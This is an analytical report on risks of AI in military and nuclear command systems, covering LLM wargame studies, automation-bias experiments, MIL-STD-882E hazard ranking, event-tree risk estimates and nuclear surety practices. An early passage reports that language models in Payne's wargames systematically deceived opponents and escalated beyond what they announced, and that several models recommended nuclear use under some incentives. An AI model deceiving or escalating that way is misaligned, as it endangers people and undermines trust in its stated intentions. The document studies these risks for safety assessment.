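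*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Of the 21 actions available to players, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less. The models simulated whole teams of players, but poorly. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and their decisions did not change significantly when the researchers described them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths".

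The newer models in Payne's games kept track of their opponents and systematically deceived them. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further. This behaviour is more coherent than the sudden escalation in the 2024 simulations, though not obviously safer. The results are also only loosely comparable, because the later researchers changed the game as well as the models.

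Only one of these studies, by Lamparth and colleagues, had human experts play the same game as the models. For the others, nobody knows whether people would have shown more restraint under the same rules.

### Why simulated rates don't carry over to real crises

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state in a crisis, choosing from five options | Recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers |
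| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a state that expects to win and faces no retaliation | Recommended a launch in 90 of 90 answers |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game but only one when it answers a single question. Most of the rest probably comes from the incentives. In Touchent's game, launching always won and carried no penalty, whereas Jensen and colleagues kept no score.

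The absence of real deaths in a wargame may affect people and models differently. Payne suggests that people avoid nuclear weapons partly out of fear, which models may lack. Lamparth and colleagues cite early US military attempts to replace human players with computer models, which made play more "rational" but led to more nuclear use. Human players also know the war isn't real, so even a human baseline would be an imperfect guide to what leaders would do.

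The results also depend on which options the models are given. Jensen and colleagues did not let models ask for more information or suggest consulting allies. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Simulations in which a model plays a leader also leave out the staff who would read an adviser's draft and might object to it.

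Wargames can still show that a behaviour is possible and which conditions make it more common. A single game showed that Gemini 3 Flash could choose all-out nuclear war, but it takes far more games to show that a model won't. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out war in 14 appearances, yet a model with a 19 per cent chance of choosing it in each appearance would have about a one in twenty chance of never doing so in 14 independent appearances.

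### How people respond to AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden picture. After answering, most of them received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

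People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more than no course would, although Horowitz and Kahn did not test one. Their figures combine switches to right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on AI more than automation bias. Relying on the AI was sometimes reasonable, since participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

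Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

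The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

These results are encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers in their early twenties, and experienced officers may behave differently. The civilians took the test three years earlier, when most people had seen less of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains the gap but acknowledge they can't prove it.

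Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is doubtful, because the 516 cadet rounds in the analysis almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they must include many in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds would count as having rejected the advice. Too little trust in AI can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

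### Is human approval enough?

There are reasonable arguments for relying on human approval. People kept the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 from escalating, and West Point cadets seldom gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. A person can also draw on knowledge that nobody gave the machine.

But in all these cases people had evidence that did not come from the system they were checking. The NORAD crews had other sensors, and the cadets looked at a picture and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features that identified the aircraft, so nobody could check the advice. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias. An officer who sees only a finished assessment is in much the same position as someone in those harder rounds.

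Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its operators miss a tenth of them, so one error gets through. If an improved version makes only 2 errors in 1,000, but the operators have come to trust it and miss half of them, one error still gets through.

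Approval also comes too late to restore an option that the model left out. If a planning tool avoided concessions as consistently as the models in Payne's games, a leader might choose carefully among three drafts without seeing a compromise. Human staff have blind spots too. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, expert teams that acted aggressively on the first move did so again on the second 94 per cent of the time. None of these experiments compared a staff using the tool with the same staff working without it, which would be the fair comparison.

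Human approval is worth requiring but is not sufficient. How much protection it gives depends on the information, training and time the approver has.

The officer needs independent data and should, as the cadets did, record a judgement before seeing the model's. The display should show how well the tool has performed in similar conditions. If a language model wrote the advice, the officer should also see how its answers varied over repeated runs, and at least one option that people drafted without the model.

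Training should make officers good enough to do the task without the tool, because otherwise they can't recognise its mistakes. Instructors should plant errors in practice exercises, including some after a long run of good advice. Officers also need to know that they can refuse the tool's advice without harming their careers. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, and better individual judgement may not prevent them.

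The aircraft experiments do not show how much time operators need to notice errors, because the harder rounds both shortened the time limit and hid more of the picture. An armed force would have to find out by planting errors in exercises and timing how long its own operators take to notice them. If a real crisis would leave less time than that, the analysis should not count human approval as a safeguard. The system then needs a safe default for when nobody has finished checking. The default for a nuclear launch should be to do nothing, but people may die if a missile defence system does nothing, so commanders have to set its limits before they switch it on.

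### Using simulations in a risk assessment

If a military command wants a language model to draft options during crises, an assessor cannot meaningfully estimate the risk by multiplying the rate of nuclear use in one of these experiments by the number of crises expected in the next decade. The researchers' scenarios are not a representative sample of real crises, and the model would not be making the decision.

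The experiments are more useful as a list of things to test. They suggest adding a deadline, changing the language, swapping the countries and repeating the question. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version, so the assessor should test the exact system the command plans to use.

For example, the assessor could run 100 scenarios 20 times each, with and without a deadline. If the system drafted a nuclear threat in 3 per cent of runs without a deadline and 15 per cent with one, the fivefold increase would reveal a weakness in the system, though neither figure would predict what would happen in a real crisis. The command could then bar the system from drafting nuclear options and repeat the test.

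The same test can compare different models if it resembles the job they would do. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A military command that wanted help with treaty negotiations would therefore learn little from the crisis results.

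Experiments on people can also expose weak assumptions in a risk estimate. The earlier missile-warning example assumed that an operator would miss 1 false report in 100, so a false warning would get past both checks about once in 1,000 years. If the operator missed 8 in 100, roughly the rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice, the estimate would become once in 125 years. The cadets were identifying aircraft in pictures, which is a different job from missile warning, so the second estimate is no more trustworthy than the first. But the estimate depends heavily on how often operators miss errors, so the air force should measure this with its own crews before counting them as a safeguard.

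## Can a rare catastrophe be ranked and given a probability?

Before an American weapon enters service, engineers list the ways it could cause harm and rank each hazard by severity and probability. They follow a Department of Defense standard, *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). The method suits hazards such as fuel leaks, which can hurt a limited number of people and happen often enough to count. An accidental nuclear war could kill millions and has never happened, so its severity and probability are both hard to rank.

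The 2012 edition is still in use. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the most current version, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May. By October 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), but had not yet decided whether to recommend a successor, 882F.

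### How the standard ranks a hazard

There are four severity classes. A hazard belongs in a class if it could cause any one of the harms listed for that class, including environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
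| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Probability has six levels. An appendix suggests figures for five of them, and the sixth, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Combining severity with probability gives the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
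|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

These figures mean little without a stated exposure, such as one flight hour, one missile firing or the whole life of an aircraft. A fault with a 1 in 2 million chance per flight hour counts as improbable, but a fleet that flies 2 million hours a year would have it about once a year on average.

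According to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association, a committee chose the cut-off at one in a million, a number that came from the munitions world, where it seemed unattainably low. Nobody seems to have derived it from a view about how much risk of disaster is tolerable.

The level of a risk determines who may accept it. Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering defence systems, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Only an official at the level of a programme executive officer may accept serious risks, and only the acquisition executive of the military service or of the whole department may accept high ones. Before either accepts a risk, a representative of the system's users, equal in rank to the accepting official, must agree. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no newer version.

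### One death and a nuclear war get the same rank

The top severity class covers any event that kills at least one person, so it includes both the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed three people, and a nuclear war.

Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a single soldier, and another has the same chance of starting a war that kills 10 million people. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 0.0000005 expected deaths for the first system and 5 for the second. The matrix ranks both hazards as medium, so a programme manager could accept either one without the users' agreement. Making the war a thousand times less likely would not change its rank, because the matrix puts all probabilities below one in a million at the same level.

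Nuclear weapons go through separate safety reviews, so nobody would field a launch system on a programme manager's signature alone. The weakness matters more for software outside the nuclear forces, which may never go through those reviews. A tool that summarises intelligence, for example, could introduce mistakes into a president's briefing.

Starting the top severity class at one death makes sense for the standard's everyday work. Any hazard that could kill a mechanic goes in that class, and a designer can't play it down by pointing to something worse. A service can approve its own definitions if it derives them from the existing tables, which probably leaves room to add tiers above one death. The 2023 amendment did not add any, judging by the changes listed in DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. It added a definition of civilian harm and made engineers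 identify the relevant requirements. Those changes are useful, but a strike that kills one civilian is still in the same class as one that kills 100,000.

### For software, a workload instead of a probability

The standard is frank about software. Estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", and past data cannot supply the answer, because engineers write most software for one particular use. The Department of Defense therefore asks how much control the software has and how bad the worst outcome could be. Those two answers set the minimum amount of checking. For a catastrophic outcome, the requirements are:

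| Control category | Role of the software | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone to step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | Same as category 1 |
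| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous and supplies no safety information | None |

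The missile-warning tool's category depends on whether the radar data count as "independent". If the data reach the crew through separate software, the tool fits category 3. If the same software also processes the radar data, the tool arguably belongs in category 2, and engineers must analyse its code as well.

An appendix sets example risk levels by counting the independent interlocks or human actions that would still stand between a software defect and a catastrophe. With three the risk is low, with two medium, with one serious, and with none high. A programme manager might therefore accept the warning tool's risk because a radar check and an alert crew provide safeguards. If someone then discovered that both rely on the same faulty picture, no independent safeguard would remain, and the decision would move to the acquisition executive. This is a sensible way to handle common-mode failure,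 but it only works if someone looks for the shared flaw.

Counting safeguards gives a tired officer with ten seconds to decide the same weight as a mechanical lock. Another part of the standard corrects for this by ranking ways of reducing risk from most to least effective, with design changes at the top and procedures and training at the bottom. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could be catastrophic. An AI tool whose only safeguard was an officer trained to double-check it would go against that advice.

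The required analysis is also poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers can read all of a network's code and still not know how it will classify an unfamiliar object, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work at the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command to adapt safety certification to AI.

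### Limits for reactors, weapons and launches

A numerical limit avoids the matrix by setting a maximum probability for one specific disaster. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states agree on such a limit for accidental nuclear launch, and suggest 1 in 10 million a year. States would start from the broader goal that AI in nuclear command and control should not raise the risk of nuclear use at all. Each state could then choose its own mix of people, AI and older equipment, as long as the whole system stayed under the limit.

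The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed equipment, such as backup safety systems, without asking how likely each accident was. A 1975 study put probabilities on reactor accidents, and regulators took up its methods more widely after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. The commission illustrates this approach with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which leaves the manufacturer to choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

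Saltini and Pan's limit is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but a nuclear launch could easily be more than ten times as deadly as a reactor accident. If all nine nuclear-armed states only barely met the limit, the world would face about a 1 in 11,000 chance of an accidental launch per century. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that even the lowest achievable probability might be unacceptably high.

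The United States already has stricter limits for the weapons themselves. The Department of Defense allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. In abnormal conditions, such as a plane crash, fire or lightning strike, the limit is one in a million, according to Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* Under an older manual, the Department of Defense sets these limits and the Department of Energy designs weapons to meet them, with devices that block stray signals.

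Weapons may not meet the limits set for them. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an account of an expert panel's findings, reported that most of the stockpile at the time would need modification or retirement to meet the modern criteria, and that for some weapons the data for a credible analysis did not exist. The limits also apply only before the proper signals arrive. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the signals are genuine and every device has worked as designed. Saltini and Pan's limit would cover that case, which is the one that AI is more likely to affect.

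Their proposal is weakest on verification. They argue that a ban on certain kinds of AI would be very hard to verify because software is intangible. A limit on probability would be even harder to verify, since a rival could not check the calculation without seeing the warning and command systems it is based on. The limit looks more useful as a rule that a government applies to itself.

### An event tree for a false warning

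Saltini and Pan would check whether a system meets such a limit using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into chains of events and combines their probabilities. One of its main tools is the event tree. An analyst starts with something going wrong, then adds two branches for each safeguard, one where it stops the accident and one where it fails. Multiplying the frequency of the first event by the probabilities along the path where every safeguard fails gives the frequency of the accident.

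Suppose that warning software falsely reports a missile attack four times a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails | False reports that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other sensors | 1 in 100 | One every 25 years |
| Duty crew | 1 in 50 | One every 1,250 years |
| Conference of senior officers | 1 in 50 | One every 62,500 years |
| National leader's refusal to launch | 1 in 200 | One every 12.5 million years |

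The system narrowly meets the limit of one launch in 10 million years, and only because the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the false reports come from a flaw in software that also merges the data from the other sensors. When the flaw occurs, the comparison confirms the false report, and the crew and the senior officers see the same convincing picture. If all three checks fail every time, a false report reaches the leader once every 25 years and causes a launch once every 5,000 years. That is 2,000 times the limit, even though nothing has changed for the other 99 per cent of false reports. A leader might also be more likely to believe a warning that every adviser has confirmed. If that raised the chance of launching from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, a launch would happen once every 500 years.

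If nothing else changed, the shared flaw would have to cause no more than one false report in a million for the system to fall back under the limit.

### Why testing can't show one in a million

Engineers might try to prove by repeated testing that the flaw is this rare. To calculate how many tests they need, suppose that the tests are independent and that each has a probability p of revealing a failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n.

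A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

A thousand tests without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. Showing that it is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million without a failure. In the invented example, actual false reports arrive four times a year, so collecting 3 million of them would take 750,000 years.

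In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months of command. Under the same rule, dividing 3 by 27 gives an upper bound of 0.11 failures a month, so even this record is compatible with more than one loss of contact a year.

A simulator could quickly produce 3 million false reports, but the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions the system will face. Three million small variations on 50 scenarios count as much closer to 50 tests than to 3 million. The simulator is also unlikely to include a flaw that nobody has thought of. And if developers retrain the model, the old tests no longer describe the system unless there is an argument that the changes don't matter.

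Probabilistic risk assessment can get round this problem if the safeguards fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million. Testing each one separately to the 1-in-100 level takes about 300 trials, or 900 in total instead of 3 million. Reactor engineers can use this method because they often have good reasons to treat failures of a pump and a valve as independent. For the warning system, those 900 trials would not show whether the safeguards share a flaw, and a shared flaw accounted for nearly all the risk. Evidence of independence has to come from the design, for example from tracing which software handles which data.

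### What Strategic Command already measures

The US military does put numbers on its nuclear command system. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that sets out how the armed services should test nuclear weapons and report their reliability. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that Hayes directs, obtained the instruction under freedom of information law.

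One required figure is the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out. Another is the probability that a warhead will detonate at its target, leaving aside enemy action. War planners use only the warhead figure to estimate how much damage an attack would cause. In Hayes's example, which uses invented numbers, a warhead figure of 90 per cent and a crew figure of 85 per cent give a 76.5 per cent chance of success, but a planner using only the warhead figure would put it at 90 per cent.

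These calculations also assume that the order is valid. They measure whether the weapons will work when a president wants them to, not whether an order might rest on a false warning. A command could follow the instruction perfectly and still have no estimate for any row of the event tree above. The published parts of the instruction contain no measures of how often AI gives false alarms or how it performs against deliberately misleading data. Other classified rules may cover these gaps, and Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

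Hayes thinks the figures could give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The calculation has clear gaps, but the effect on presidents is conjecture, since there is no evidence that a president has ever weighed these figures in a crisis.

In 1987 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, argued that no single probability could describe whether a nuclear command system would stay connected during an attack. The probability would change from hour to hour as aircraft flew out of range, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed radio signals. Strategic Command grades one radio link green if it works 99 per cent of the time and red if it works less than 96 per cent. This works well for finding a broken antenna in peacetime but is a poor guide to how the link would perform in a nuclear war.

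### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the reactor method needs changes before it can work for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. Its behaviour can also change with new training, and it may fail in ways no one anticipated. The researchers compare assessing AI to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

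Their framework is for general-purpose AI and its effects on society, not weapons. Assessors begin with the system's features, such as its abilities, knowledge and tools, and ask what harm each could lead to. This is meant to catch hazards that a list of well-known dangers would miss. They then trace the steps between feature and harm in both directions. For a military language model, they might start from its ability to summarise intercepted messages and work forward to a mistaken alert, or work back from the alert to everything that could have caused it.

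For each path, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A severity scale with tenfold bands would place one death and 10 million deaths seven bands apart. This would fix the worst fault of MIL-STD-882E, which puts both in the same category.

Bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but the uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply them. Suppose that each of the four failure chances in the event tree is a band spanning a factor of ten, with the invented figure in the middle. The range for the whole chain then spans a factor of 10,000, from one launch in 125,000 years to one in 1.25 billion. All four values are unlikely to lie at the same end by chance, though they might if one optimistic team chose them all. The limit of one in 10 million years falls well inside the range, so even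 without a shared flaw the assessors could not tell whether the system passes.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Reactor safety methods were developed for equipment such as pumps and pipes, which fails by accident, but an enemy can choose when to make a warning tool fail. Even if the tool fails only once in a million times on ordinary data, that rate is irrelevant when an enemy designs a signal to fool it. Analysts can respond by making the attack the first event in the event tree and asking how each safeguard would perform once the attack is under way. Red teams can supply some evidence for the later branches, but tests can't show how often attacks will occur, because that depends on what a foreign government wants.

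A figure goes out of date even without an attacker. Hayes points out that communications equipment changes much faster than the missiles it serves, so reliability figures can describe an older system than the one in use. AI models change even faster, so anyone giving an estimate for a warning tool should state which software version and conditions it covers.

The figure "one in 12.5 million" also looks more precise than it is, because it is a product of guesses. Anyone who needs a better result can get one by changing a guess. Halving the assumed failure rate of the senior officers' conference from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 doubles the time between launches to 25 million years, and no outsider could show that the new rate was wrong. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational failures badly, and three of the four safeguards in the example consist of people.

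The best reply is that officials who leave out the number are still guessing. An official who approves a warning tool because "a human stays in the loop" has assumed that the human will catch nearly every error, but nobody can challenge that assumption because it isn't written down. With an event tree, a critic can point to the 1 in 50 and ask where it came from. Saltini and Pan add that states that tried and failed to calculate the risk would at least learn that a promise of human control doesn't show the risk is low.

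That reply justifies doing the calculation, but not trusting the final figure. The calculation is much more useful for comparing two designs than for estimating the risk of one. In the example, the shared flaw makes a launch about 2,500 times more frequent, and this ratio stays the same whether false reports arrive four times a year or forty, and whether the leader would launch once in 200 times or once in 20. An air force can therefore prefer separate software without knowing how a leader would react, which nobody can measure.

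A limit also works better for rejecting a system than for approving it. Officials have a strong reason to refuse a system that exceeds the limit even on generous assumptions. Passing shows only that the accidents someone thought of look rare, provided that the safeguards are as separate as the analyst believed, so approval should also require evidence from the system's design. For instance, keeping one sensor channel entirely free of the shared software would restore the first safeguard in the example and cut the frequency of a launch from once in 5,000 years to about once in 500,000. That is still about 20 times the limit, so the crew and the senior officers would also need their own access to that channel.

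## Which nuclear weapon safety practices carry over to AI?

An American nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. Testing cannot prove that a weapon meets both requirements, so the people who build and guard the weapons rely on safety devices, coded locks, paired crews and outside reviewers. This system is called nuclear surety.

Hays (2026) calls the two requirements positive and negative control in *On the Precipice*, a study of how to modernise the US nuclear command system (NC3). The requirements conflict because most obstacles to misuse also hinder a genuine order. (Peter Hays is not the Peter Hayes who analysed Strategic Command's testing instruction.)

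Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer who can launch a missile alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without orders and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to carry out a real order. Requiring two officers to act together cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to 1 in a million, if they go wrong independently, but raises the chance that a real order fails to about 2 in 100. Adding a second pair of officers who could also launch the missile would cut that failure rate to about 1 in 2,500, but double the chance of an unauthorised launch.

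Missile-warning software faces a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed launches.

### How surety works

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards:

- An accident must not produce a nuclear explosion, even if a crew has to jettison the weapon.
- Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without a proper order.
- No weapon may arm, launch or release inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in a plausible accident.
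- Nobody may gain unauthorised access, physically or digitally, that could lead to the loss or misuse of a weapon.

The fourth standard used to require only "adequate security". In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a senior official said the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. The new wording takes effect only after the department and the armed services issue detailed rules for it.

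Several layers of protection support these standards. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during almost any operation with a nuclear weapon, and both must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. People who know how to bypass a weapon's protections may not serve on a two-person team with access to a weapon. Everyone who handles the weapons goes through a personnel reliability programme, which keeps checking them after they are hired.

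Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. To protect against accidents, modern warheads also have "strong links", which block electrical power from the detonators unless the links receive a signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. "Weak links" are essential parts that fail early in a fire, so the warhead becomes a dud before the strong links can fail.

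The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires two independent safeguards against each credible accident that could cause an unintended detonation during the department's own work on nuclear explosives. Safeguards that work only in combination count as one. The department ranks design changes above procedures, as MIL-STD-882E does, and prefers physical protection that works without having to be activated.

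Finally, study groups review each weapon system before it enters service, again within two years, and then at least every five years. Their members come from the armed services, Strategic Command and other agencies, and must not be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system.

### Goldsboro and Minot

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The parachute of one bomb opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming sequence as though the crew had released it over a target. A switch that the crew had left in the safe position prevented a nuclear explosion. In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, a weapon safety specialist at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, called the bomb's safeguards inadequate. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could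 plausibly have closed the switch.

Paired crews and background checks were irrelevant in this accident because nobody had tried to misuse a weapon. Only the bomb's design mattered, and it had fewer independent safeguards than it seemed to. A bomb that drops out of a disintegrating plane will leave the aircraft, fall and open its parachute, so those three steps were not independent safeguards. The switch was independent of them because it depended on a person's decision to use the bomb. An AI warning system could also have fewer independent safeguards than it seems to if its confirmations all come from one merged picture.

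On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a B-52, believing that they carried dummies. The bomber flew them to Louisiana the next day. The weapons worked properly, but people made mistakes at several stages. Planners had changed which missiles should go, but the storage crew's paperwork did not show the change. Crews did not properly inspect the missiles in storage, during transport or at loading, and a member of the flight crew checked only the side of the plane that held the dummies. Nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours.

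The coded locks and safety devices still made an explosion very unlikely. But the reliability programme had approved the people involved, and having several crews check the missiles helped little when each could assume that another had done it. Having four people review an AI system could fail in the same way.

Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could help prevent errors like those of 2007. Software that tracked every warhead might well have caught those errors. But it could also have repeated them if it relied on the same outdated paperwork, and crews who trusted the software might have looked even less carefully.

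Before a flight test, the Department of Defense requires staff to confirm, as late as they practically can, that the test unit isn't a real warhead. They inspect its seals and markings and measure its radiation, so they don't have to trust the label. In 1979, NORAD made the opposite mistake of treating a test as real, when a simulated attack appeared on live screens. A warning tool needs a similar check, close to the point of use, to confirm that its data come from real sensors and not from an exercise.

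### Two people need two sources

Two-person control fits changes to an AI system well. One engineer could propose a new model or alarm setting, and a second, able to recognise a bad change, would have to approve it. The ban on people who know how to bypass a weapon's protections also has a sensible equivalent. Anyone who can secretly alter a warning model should not be one of the officers who confirm its warnings.

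Judging the model's output is harder. Two officers who read the same AI summary without seeing the underlying data can't recognise the summary's errors, so they don't meet the manual's condition for two-person control. Under the Energy Department's counting rule, they would count as one safeguard. At least one of them needs a separate source of data, and a second copy of the model wouldn't qualify.

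Personnel reliability checks carry over in part. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that military AI needs something similar to the nuclear screening programme, though he acknowledges that programme has had lapses. He points to reported cases in which talking to AI systems changed people's behaviour, which the original programme had no reason to look for. Screening is also harder to apply to AI because private companies build most advanced systems, often for ordinary customers, whereas governments have always controlled nuclear weapons work. The Pentagon could vet the staff who adapt a model for nuclear work, but it would struggle to vet everyone who helped to train it.

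### Locks and safe failures

Coded locks carry over to AI fairly literally. If a planning tool has no access to launch codes and no connection through which to send an order, an error in its reasoning can't directly launch a weapon. The military can also divide access between systems, much as it divides secret information between people so that nobody can arm a weapon alone. Hays points out that the locks are designed to slow the process, which could conflict with the use of AI built for speed.

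A strong link needs a signal that random electrical noise almost never produces. Engineers could design warning messages the same way, so that a damaged message shows up as damaged and not as an attack. This would have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip changed digits in NORAD's missile count.

This protects the message but not the judgement in it, so a neural network can still send a correctly formatted warning that was triggered by a flock of geese. A neural network also has no natural equivalent of a weak link, since it will usually give some answer even when its input is nothing like its training data. Separate software could withhold the answer in those cases, but only if it could detect that the input was unfamiliar.

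An AI tool that warns of attacks may have no safe way to fail. A broken warhead should not detonate, but a broken warning tool that goes silent could hide a real attack. It is probably best for the tool to display a prominent message that it isn't working, and for the crew to have practised without it.

### Reviewers who did not build the system

The study groups are probably the most useful part of surety to copy. Their members have to form their own judgements, and the final report includes minority opinions. After the members sign the report, nobody may change it except to correct administrative errors. If they find a serious hazard, the chair can recommend stopping operations immediately. A warning tool would have its first study while engineers could still change the design cheaply, and another before it went into service.

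These groups have limited power. The armed service that runs the weapon convenes the group, chooses its chair and can reject its findings if the service gives a reason. The group may also propose rules that let a system keep operating with a known weakness. It disbands after the service accepts its report. A group with the same powers reviewing military AI could identify a dangerous tool but not stop its use.

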